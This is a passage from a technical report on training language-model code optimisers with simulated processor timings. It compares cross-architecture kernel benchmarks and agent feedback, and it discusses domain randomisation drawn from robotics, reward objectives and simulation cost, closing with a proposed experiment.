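| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 22% | 14% | 22% |

Most models did worse on Kunpeng than on x86 and worse still on Sunway. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of public example code. Opus 4.7 was as reliable on Kunpeng as on x86, but the share of its correct routines that beat the standard library fell from 52% on x86 to 32% on Kunpeng. The two chips use different libraries, so the drop may only mean that the Kunpeng library is harder to beat.

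The models sometimes invented instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's program failed to compile because it used a nonexistent instruction for complex-number multiplication, with a name that follows Arm's conventions. A coding agent that saw the compiler's error message could have tried something else.

*CodegenBench* measures how familiar a model is with an architecture. Li and colleagues did not train the models on timings from any chip, so poor results on Sunway are not evidence of overfitting to a simulator or another source of timings. A model could be very familiar with Sunway's instructions and still have learned to favour optimisations that suit only one simulated processor.

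In *KernelGenBench*, a similar comparison that added feedback, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 110 PyTorch operations in Triton for six hardware platforms from different manufacturers. With a single attempt at each operation, Claude Opus 4.6 got 37% to 46% right, depending on the platform. When it could run and repair its code as an agent in Claude Code, it got 83% to 96% right. The agent used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the five non-NVIDIA platforms as on NVIDIA's.

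Feedback helped less with speed. On one anonymous platform, correct kernels averaged about a fifth of the reference speed with or without feedback. AKO4all, an agent specialised in kernels, did better with the same Opus model. Its correct kernels matched the reference speed on NVIDIA and were 7% to 12% faster on four of the other platforms, but reached only 30% of the reference speed on the anonymous one. These averages cover only the operations each agent got right, so small differences between them mean little.

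The results of another specialised agent, AutoKernel, depended much more on the platform. With the GLM-5.0 model, it got 87% of operations right on NVIDIA and 25% on Iluvatar CoreX. The agent's lack of knowledge was not the only problem, since some failures on Iluvatar came from a compiler that rejected language features, hung or crashed.

### Responding to feedback or repeating familiar recipes

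An agent that receives timings may still propose much the same code as before. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose settings without feedback by requesting CUDA kernels for ten input sizes. The models kept choosing the same few settings, such as 256 threads per block, even when prompted to optimise for a particular size. On a large softmax, an operation that turns scores into probabilities, 256 threads took 1.76 times as long as the best choice of 1,024. Models that don't adjust their settings to an input size stated in the prompt may well not adjust them to a cache size either.

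Timings did not fully solve this problem. Redko and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b and Optuna, a conventional search program, 50 attempts each to choose settings for CUDA code that was otherwise fixed. Optuna found the faster settings for 14 of 18 workloads. On average, code using the model's best settings took 8% longer to run than code using Optuna's for matrix multiplication, and 23% longer for softmax. The model also tried a narrower range of settings. For softmax, 84% of its proposed thread counts fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of Optuna's.

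In another experiment, agents revised whole programs over five rounds, using error messages and performance results. They worked in either CUDA or TVM IR, a compiler's internal language that is much rarer than CUDA in public code. The table shows the share of correct programs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model tested.

| Tasks | CUDA, round 1 | CUDA, round 5 | TVM IR, round 1 | TVM IR, round 5 |
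|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, usual sizes | 62% | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Fused operations, usual sizes | 43% | 73% | 44% | 35% |
| Single operations, small sizes | 47% | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Fused operations, small sizes | 35% | 56% | 77% | 49% |

Feedback increased correctness in CUDA but reduced it in TVM IR. Redko and colleagues suggest that the model didn't know TVM IR well enough to use the feedback. But the agent also started from a working program in TVM IR, which any ambitious change could break, while in CUDA it had to write a new program. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to familiarity alone. An agent that keeps its best correct version, as in the Arm tests, would not end up worse off after a failed revision.

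An agent's results also depend on how it uses its attempts. In *LLM4LLM* (2026), three models each produced a correct kernel for all 100 tasks when given ten rounds of feedback. But ten independent attempts often produced faster kernels, because the agents with feedback spent many rounds repairing a single version. Starting again several times with a short summary of earlier results gave the best average speedup over ordinary PyTorch for all three models.

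There is also evidence that detailed hardware measurements can help. In *Less is more*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol rewrite 128 GPU kernels with four sets of measurements, such as how busy the memory was. The best single set gave an average speedup of 1.332, and choosing the best set for each kernel gave 1.429. Some of this increase would occur even if the measurements made no difference, because the fastest of four attempts is usually faster than any one of them. Their own method, which doesn't have this advantage because it chooses the measurements before rewriting, also did better than fixed sets.

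### A model trained on one processor's timings

None of these experiments used a model trained on timings from a single simulated chip, so they are only indirect evidence of how such a model would behave. Without feedback from a new processor, the model would probably repeat whatever its training rewarded, just as general-purpose models kept choosing 256 threads.

Timings from the new processor should help most when the instruction set stays the same, because the model's code still runs there. If the agent also times the original program and keeps the fastest version, it can avoid reversals on the inputs it tests, but it will still have a transfer loss if none of its versions suits the new chip. Suppose a model trained on a Haswell has learned to split sums over about three accumulators, and it tries two, three and four on a Skylake. The version with four takes one cycle per addition, while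 the ideal version with eight takes half a cycle. Feedback reduces the transfer loss from 2.7 to 2, but the model would have to try more accumulators to remove the rest.

With a new instruction set, the agent has to write code that compiles and gives the right answer before it can use timings to make that code faster. It would not learn to use Arm's matrix tiles from more accurate timings on a simulated Skylake.

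A direct test would compare the trained model with the same model before that training, running both as agents on a second processor with the same number of attempts and the same feedback. If the trained model found faster code than the original, its experience on the first processor would have helped on the second. If it found slower code, the training would have made it worse at adapting, even with timings from the new processor.

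## Randomising processor parameters during training

Training a code optimiser on one processor's timings doesn't separate the optimisations that help on every chip from those that help only on that one. Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they train robots in simulators that don't quite match the real world. Many of them use domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings so that the robot can't rely on any one set of values. Someone training a code optimiser could do the same with cache sizes, pipeline widths and instruction timings. The resulting code would probably run faster on unfamiliar chips, but it could be slower on the chip a user has.

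### Results from robotics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from camera images. All the training images came from a simulator, which randomly varied the positions of the camera, lights and objects, and the colours and patterns on every surface. The images looked unrealistic, yet the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. Its error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomisation did not eliminate the difference in accuracy between simulated and real images.

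In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the physics instead. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and the simulator drew new values for 95 parameters, such as the weight of each part of the arm and the friction under the puck. The researchers then ran the trained controllers on a real arm.

| Controller | Success in varied simulations | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
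|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Random settings, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Random settings, last eight steps as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Random settings, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

There were few real-world trials, but the gap between the first row and the others is too large to be chance. The controller with memory could work out from the first few pushes how the arm and puck behaved, and adjust. A language model that rewrites a program without seeing any timings resembles the controllers without memory, since it has to pick a single behaviour for all chips. A coding agent that can time its code on the target chip is closer to the controller with memory.

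Success depended heavily on which parameters were varied. When Peng and colleagues varied everything except the delay between actions, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. It fell to 48% when they fixed only the friction, and to 64% when they fixed only the weights of the arm's parts.

The ranges over which parameters are randomised also matter. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained controllers for walking robots in one simulator and used a second simulator as a stand-in for the real world. They started with default ranges for mass, damping and gravity, tested the controller in the second simulator, and adjusted the ranges to improve its score there. Compared with the default ranges, the adjusted ones raised the score by 102% on average for a one-legged robot and by 80% for a two-legged one. This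 method needs repeated tests on the target, so it can't prepare an optimiser for a chip that doesn't exist yet.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found in *Active Domain Randomization* that some settings are more useful for training than others. In a game about landing a spacecraft, engine strength could range from 8 to 20, and weak engines made the task harder. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11 gave better results over the whole range than sampling evenly from 8 to 20. For code, the equivalent might be to simulate small caches more often, because a poor tile size slows code the most there.

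Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that randomising training conditions widely may make a controller cautious even on the standard robot. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that overly broad ranges can cause this caution without fixing the failures that occur in real use.

In a small experiment in *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone had to balance a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% in either direction. The controller trained on varied settings scored 643 in varied tests, compared with 440 for the one trained on fixed settings. The controller trained on varied settings scored 7% lower during training, but individual scores varied far more than that, and the two controllers trained under different conditions. The benefit is therefore much clearer than the drawback in this case, probably in part because the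 range was narrow.

### Average, worst case and worst fraction

Let S(p, c) be the speedup of program p on configuration c. An optimiser trained on many configurations needs a rule for combining these speedups into one score, and there are three obvious candidates:

- the average of S(p, c) over all configurations
- the lowest S(p, c) on any configuration
- the average of S(p, c) over the worst fraction of configurations, such as the 30% where p does worst

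In the matrix example, these rules can lead to different tile sizes. Suppose training uses ten configurations, eight with a 1 MiB cache and two with a 256 KiB cache, and memory traffic alone determines the runtime. Tiles of 100 then make the program 50 times faster on all ten configurations. Tiles of 200 make it 100 times faster on the eight with the larger cache but barely speed it up on the other two.

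| Objective | Score for tiles of 100 | Score for tiles of 200 | Preferred size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 80.2 | 200 |
| Worst case | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| Average over the worst 30% | 50 | 34 | 100 |

The size of the fraction determines how cautious the third rule is. With the worst half instead of the worst 30%, tiles of 200 would score 60.4 and win. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026) describes EPOpt, a 2017 method that trains robots on a worst fraction. He and Xu consider this caution useful when the target is unknown and failure would be serious, and a waste of performance otherwise.

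The best tile size also depends on how the speedups are averaged. An ordinary average gives about the same weight to an improvement from 50 to 100 as to a drop from 50 to 1, although the improvement only halves a short runtime and the drop makes it 50 times longer. Tiles of 100 would be much better for minimising the total runtime over the ten chips, because tiles of 200 would cause about ten times as much traffic in total. Tiles of 100 also have the higher geometric mean speedup, 50 compared with 40.

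A sensible default reward for training is therefore the average logarithm of the speedup, which ranks programs in the same order as the geometric mean. Unlike PIE's scoring, the reward should also allow speedups below 1, so that a model is penalised when a reversal makes the program slower.

The worst-case rule depends only on the most extreme chip in the range. The next table uses the same matrices and assumptions, and gives the largest round-number tile size that fits in the smallest cache. The speedup applies to every chip in the range, including those with a 1 MiB cache.

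| Smallest cache in the range | Tile size | Speedup on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 200 | 100 |
| 256 KiB | 100 | 50 |
| 64 KiB | 50 | 25 |
| 4 KiB | 13 | about 6.5 |

Dubach and colleagues simulated caches as small as 4 KB. An optimiser that had to do well on all of their chips would be overly cautious, giving up more than nine tenths of the possible speedup on the largest cache here.

### Where randomising would help

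Much software runs on chips that its developers can't test. A program may stay in use for ten years, and an optimiser trained today may write code for processors that haven't been designed yet. Some choices, such as splitting a sum over eight running totals instead of three, are safe on a wide range of chips. Training a model on Haswell alone would not favour eight, but training it on several processor designs would, with no loss of speed on Haswell.

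Randomising also reduces the reward for exploiting a quirk of one configuration. Suppose an edit makes a program 7% faster on one configuration because of an accident of timing, but 1% slower on 19 others. An optimiser trained only on the first configuration would learn to make the edit. Across all 20, the edit makes the program 0.6% slower on average, so an optimiser trained on all of them would learn to avoid it.

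Varying the chip could bring back some of the noise that simulation removed. If one version of a program runs on a fast chip and another on a slow one, comparing their runtimes is a poor way to judge the code. Timing the original and every new version on the same configurations avoids this problem.

### Where it would not help

Sometimes no single program is good on every chip. In the Java timings, the PEXT instruction made a method 29 times faster on an Intel chip and 1.7 times slower on an AMD one. If half the training chips resembled the Intel chip and half the AMD one, PEXT would score better on both the ordinary average and the geometric mean, but half the users would get slower code. Under the worst-case rule, the optimiser would reject PEXT and lose the 29-fold gain. The best answer is a program that checks which chip it is running on and picks a version to suit, but an optimiser can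 learn to write one only if programs can identify the simulated chips the way they identify real ones.

Averaging can also discard real gains. An edit that makes code 10% faster on a fifth of the chips and 3% slower on the rest makes it 0.4% slower on average, so training would discourage it. That is reasonable for someone who ships one program to everybody, but many people who optimise code know exactly where it will run. Meta's engineers, for example, needed kernels that were fast on AMD's MI350X, and good average performance on other GPUs would have been little use.

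The most serious limitation is that randomisation does not correct errors shared by all the configurations. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that changing a robot simulator's parameters can only produce behaviour that its built-in formulas allow. For example, if the formulas leave out a kind of friction present in a real motor, no choice of parameters will reproduce it.

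The same applies to processors. An optimiser trained on an older gem5 with the faulty branch predictor would learn to remove too many branches, however much the cache sizes varied. Varying the latency of each instruction could protect against a wrong latency, but not against a missing feature. *CHIA* (2026), for instance, describes a coding agent that had to change 1,520 lines of gem5's code, as well as its settings, to match the simulator to the design of a real processor core.

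According to He and Xu, a 2018 robotics project found that randomising the simulated physics alone was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking. The researchers first had to model its motors more accurately, and then randomised what they were still unsure about. For code optimisation, this suggests correcting the simulator's known errors against a real chip before varying its parameters.

### Three alternatives

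One alternative is to vary the chips during training but also give the optimiser a description of the chip it is writing for. It could then learn to use tiles of 200 for a large cache and 100 for a small one, instead of one size for both. Dubach and colleagues' 2009 model worked this way, with some success. However, a language model might make little use of the description, as the models Redko and colleagues tested did with the input size. The description may also leave out a property that matters, which is why Peng and colleagues preferred to let their controller infer the physics from experience.

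A second option is to tune the code again on the target chip. This avoids both the simulator's errors and the differences between chips, but it requires access to the chip and new timings for every program. The effort is worthwhile for a matrix multiplication that runs all day in a data centre, but probably not for thousands of small programs that each run for a second.

The alternative that needs the least computation is to train on one configuration and use others only for selection. For example, the model writes eight versions of a program, and the user keeps the one with the best average performance over ten configurations not used in training. For PIE's 978 test programs, this would take about 9.2 million runs, or 21% of the number used to build the dataset. The same approach can select between trained models.

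Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, used this kind of selection for robots. They had 60 controllers, and testing each one on their real arm took 60 to 75 minutes. They scored each controller in simulated settings held back from training, then multiplied that score by a measure of how familiar real camera images were to the controller. The combined score predicted real performance better than either part alone, so a small amount of real data can supplement the simulations. All 60 controllers had trained on randomised settings, though, so the experiment doesn't show that selection can replace randomisation.

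The table gives the speedups each approach could reach in the matrix example if it worked perfectly.

| Approach | 1 MiB cache | 256 KiB cache |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the 1 MiB chip only | 100 | 1 |
| Randomise, worst-case rule | 50 | 50 |
| Randomise and describe the chip | 100 | 50 |
| Tune again on each chip | 100 | 50 |
| Train on the 1 MiB chip, select by worst case | 50 | 50 |

The last row holds only if at least one of the model's eight versions uses tiles of 100. Selection is limited to the versions the model writes, and a model trained for long enough on one chip may write eight that all use tiles of 200.

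### Which parameters to vary

Moore, Deakin and McIntosh-Smith (2024), in *AI-Assisted Design-Space Analysis of High-Performance Arm Processors*, measured which parameters affect runtime most. They collected more than 180,000 simulated results for four scientific programs on randomly generated Arm chips, varying 30 parameters. They trained a model for each program to predict its cycle count, then shuffled the values of one parameter at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The table shows each parameter's share of the total increase in error.

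| Parameter | miniBUDE | STREAM | TeaLeaf | MiniSweep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length | 73% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Clock speed of the nearest cache | 1% | 1% | 35% | 25% | 16% |
| Latency of the nearest cache | 1% | 1% | 36% | 24% | 15% |
| Size of the reorder buffer | 10% | 10% | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| Number of vector registers | 12% | 8% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Size of the second cache | 0% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

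Vector length, the number of bits that one vector instruction handles, mattered most on average. But it had almost no effect on TeaLeaf and MiniSweep, because less than 1% of their executed instructions were vector instructions. Someone who chose parameters after testing only miniBUDE would have ignored the nearest cache, which mattered most for two of the other programs.

These figures are only a starting point for choosing which parameters to vary, because a parameter can have a large effect on runtime without changing which version of a program is fastest. If a faster cache speeds up two versions equally, varying its speed does not help an optimiser learn which to choose. Parameters that the figures do not cover can also affect which version is fastest. Moore and colleagues kept instruction latencies fixed and did not model an instruction cache, but latency determines the best number of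 accumulators, and instruction cache size had the largest effect on the best compiler settings in Dubach and colleagues' study.

Vector length may also be a poor parameter to randomise for a dataset like PIE. Arm's newer vector instructions let one compiled program adapt to the chip's vector length, but on x86 the compiler fixes the length, so changing it would mean recompiling the program.

To choose which parameters to randomise, one could take a few hundred pairs of program versions, vary one parameter at a time and count how often the other version in a pair becomes the faster one. Parameters that rarely change which version is faster can stay fixed. This would miss some combined effects, but it would take much less compute than training an optimiser for each possible list of parameters.

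The way values are drawn matters too. Moore and colleagues varied the reorder buffer, which limits how many instructions can be in progress, from 8 to 512 entries in even steps. Increasing it beyond 152 entries made little difference, yet about 70% of the values they could draw were above that. Drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Peng and colleagues did for mass and friction, would reduce that share to about 30%.

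### Avoiding impossible chips

If a program draws every parameter independently, it will generate chips that nobody could build. For example, it may combine a very large nearest cache with a one-cycle response, although larger caches take longer to search. An optimiser trained on such chips would learn that big lookup tables carry no speed penalty. Lee gives the same warning about robots, which can learn the wrong behaviour from implausible combinations of settings.

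To prevent this, Moore and colleagues required the second cache to be larger and slower than the first, and the chip to be able to load at least one full vector at a time. Stickney, Castro and colleagues (2026) went further in *Machine Learning-Driven Early Performance Prediction Framework for Accelerated Microarchitecture Simulation*. They drew the width of the first pipeline stage at random and kept the later stages close to it. For cache latencies, they used CACTI, which estimates how long a cache of a given size and layout takes to respond.

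Software can also learn to avoid impossible settings. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) deliberately included negative body sizes in the starting range for a hopping robot. Their method shifted training towards settings where the controller scored well, and the range narrowed from between −0.1 and 0.2 to between 0.0015 and 0.09. A code optimiser would need a signal other than speedup, because speedups can be large on impossible chips and small on ordinary chips where the original program was already fast.

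A simpler approach starts from a dozen real chips and varies each one moderately. This keeps most combinations realistic and puts more of the training close to processors that people own. *Physical AI* points out that a range is of little use if it includes the real value but almost never produces anything near it. To cover future chips, one could extend the range in the direction designs have been moving, such as towards larger caches.

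A simulator can be inaccurate even when its parameters are realistic. Moore and colleagues compared their simulator with a real Marvell ThunderX2 chip and found differences of 6% to 37%, depending on the program. All their simulated chips had an unlimited number of memory *banks*, which are sections of memory that can respond at the same time. On a real chip, requests to the same bank have to wait for each other. Even an optimiser trained on all the simulated chips would learn nothing about avoiding these delays.

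### The number of simulations

Timing all of PIE's programs on several configurations multiplies the 42.8 million runs that the original dataset needed.

| Configurations per program | Runs, in millions | Multiple of PIE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 214 | 5 |
| 20 | 856 | 20 |

If an average run took ten seconds, the original 42.8 million runs would take about five days on 1,000 processor cores, and running them on 20 configurations would take about 100 days.

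Randomising need not take this much computation. Robotics researchers usually draw one new setting for each attempt, so the number of attempts stays the same. For PIE, one could draw a new configuration for each of the 1,474 training problems and time every solution to that problem on it. This would still take about 42.8 million runs and cover up to 1,474 chips. But each program would run on only one chip, so nobody could tell from the data whether a particular edit also helps on others. A reward based on the worst fraction of chips needs each program timed on several chips, and at least five if the fraction is a fifth.

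Using fewer test inputs would save even more. Anupam and colleagues found that five inputs per program are a good guide to the full set. With five inputs, 20 configurations take 100 runs, slightly fewer than one configuration takes with all the inputs of a typical PIE test problem. The program still has to give the right answer on every input, but a real computer can check that quickly because the answer doesn't depend on the simulated cache size.

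### Learned simulators

A neural network trained to imitate a simulator can be much faster than the simulator itself. *Tao* (Pandey, Yazdanbakhsh and Liu, 2024) reports that detailed simulation is around 100,000 times slower than a real processor, and that SimNet, an existing learned simulator, processes instructions more than 1,000 times faster than gem5. But models like SimNet need new training for each chip, and a detailed record of how each program runs on that chip. *Tao* also reports that, once this preparation is counted, learned simulators can be up to 17 times slower than gem5 for a simulation of a billion instructions.

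Tao, a learned simulator, reduces the simulation and training needed for each new chip. Its input is a list of the instructions a program executes, without timing information, so a fast, simple simulation can produce the list once and Tao can reuse it for every chip. Part of the network also stays the same from chip to chip, so adapting it to a new one takes less training. Altogether, Tao needed 18 times less time for training and simulation than earlier learned simulators.

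Learned simulators might suit code optimisation better than these comparisons suggest. Training an optimiser takes millions of simulations, far more than a typical hardware study, so preparing a model for each chip would add less time per simulation. However, Tao is trained on gem5's output, so it reproduces gem5's errors and adds some of its own. The optimiser will also write code unlike the programs Tao was trained on, and may find versions whose speed Tao overestimates. One could use Tao to discard the slowest versions and time the rest in gem5.

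Stickney and colleagues simulate the first 25 million instructions of a program in detail and use the results to predict its performance over 700 million. This is 25 times faster than the full simulation, with an average error of 3.2%. They also compared their method with PerfVec, a learned simulator that predicts the latency of individual instructions, for choosing between cache designs. PerfVec took about 222 hours of data collection and training and had a misprediction rate of 3.6%, compared with 115 hours and 0.14% for their method.

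The method would not work well for a code optimiser, though, because it needs a separate model for each program. About 300 randomly chosen chips were enough to train each model, which is reasonable for a standard benchmark that people use for years. For a program that a language model has just written, 300 full simulations would take far longer than timing it on 20 chips.

### An experiment that would settle the question

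No one appears to have published a comparison between a code-writing model trained on randomised processor parameters and one trained on a fixed processor. Recent work that varies these parameters mostly concerns simulators or chip design. *CAPSim* (2025), for example, adapts a learned simulator to chips with different pipeline widths and reorder buffers. Dubach and colleagues' 2009 model, which learned from 200 random chips, is the closest precedent. But it chose compiler settings instead of writing code and always received a description of the chip, and the researchers did not train a version on one chip for comparison.

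A suitable experiment would train five copies of one language model by reinforcement learning, giving each copy the same 5,000 programs and 40 attempts at each program.

| Copy | Timings for each attempt | Reward | Prompt describes the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Skylake, once | Log speedup | No |
| Fixed, varied layout | Skylake, five memory layouts | Average log speedup | No |
| Random, average | Five random chips | Average log speedup | No |
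| Random, cautious | Five random chips | Average of the two lowest log speedups | No |
| Random, described | One random chip | Log speedup | Yes |

The second copy is included because any variation in the timings might discourage overfitting. If varying the memory layout helps as much as varying the chip, randomising processor parameters is unnecessary. The original model, without this training, would serve as a baseline. Choosing among the fixed copy's outputs by how well they run on other configurations would test the alternative that needs the least compute, without training another model.

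The random chips would come from a set of 100 realistic configurations, so that each original program has to be timed only once on each. With five inputs per program and three repetitions of the whole training process, the experiment would take about 54 million gem5 runs, a quarter more than PIE took. The repetitions are necessary because two training runs with identical settings can produce models of different quality.

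The finished models would then optimise two groups of new programs. The first would be a balanced set of contest problems, such as the 255 programs that Kim and colleagues used. Most of the gains on these would come from better algorithms, which help on every chip, so this group alone might show no difference between the models. The second group would contain about 100 programs where the processor matters, such as matrix multiplications, long sums and searches through large tables.

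Each optimised program would run on 20 simulated chips within the training range, 20 outside it, and at least four real x86 processors, such as a Haswell, a Skylake, a Zen 2 and a Zen 5. The real Skylake is needed to separate the simulator's errors from the differences between chips.

Four measurements would matter most:

- the geometric mean of the speedups on each chip, counting slowdowns in full
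- the share of reversals
- the transfer loss, using the fastest version that any model or a separate search on that chip has found as the native optimum
- the speed lost on Skylake compared with the fixed model, which is the price of caution

If the difference in speed between two models typically varies by about 20% from program to program, 255 programs are enough to detect an average difference of around 3%. Detecting smaller differences would take more programs or more repetitions.

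Randomising would be worthwhile if it clearly reduced transfer loss and reversals on the real Haswell and AMD chips and made results on Skylake only a few per cent worse. If the model given a processor description did as well on those chips and no worse on Skylake, it would be the better choice whenever the target is known. If randomising helped on the simulated chips but not on the real ones, it would be better to spend the money on correcting the simulator.
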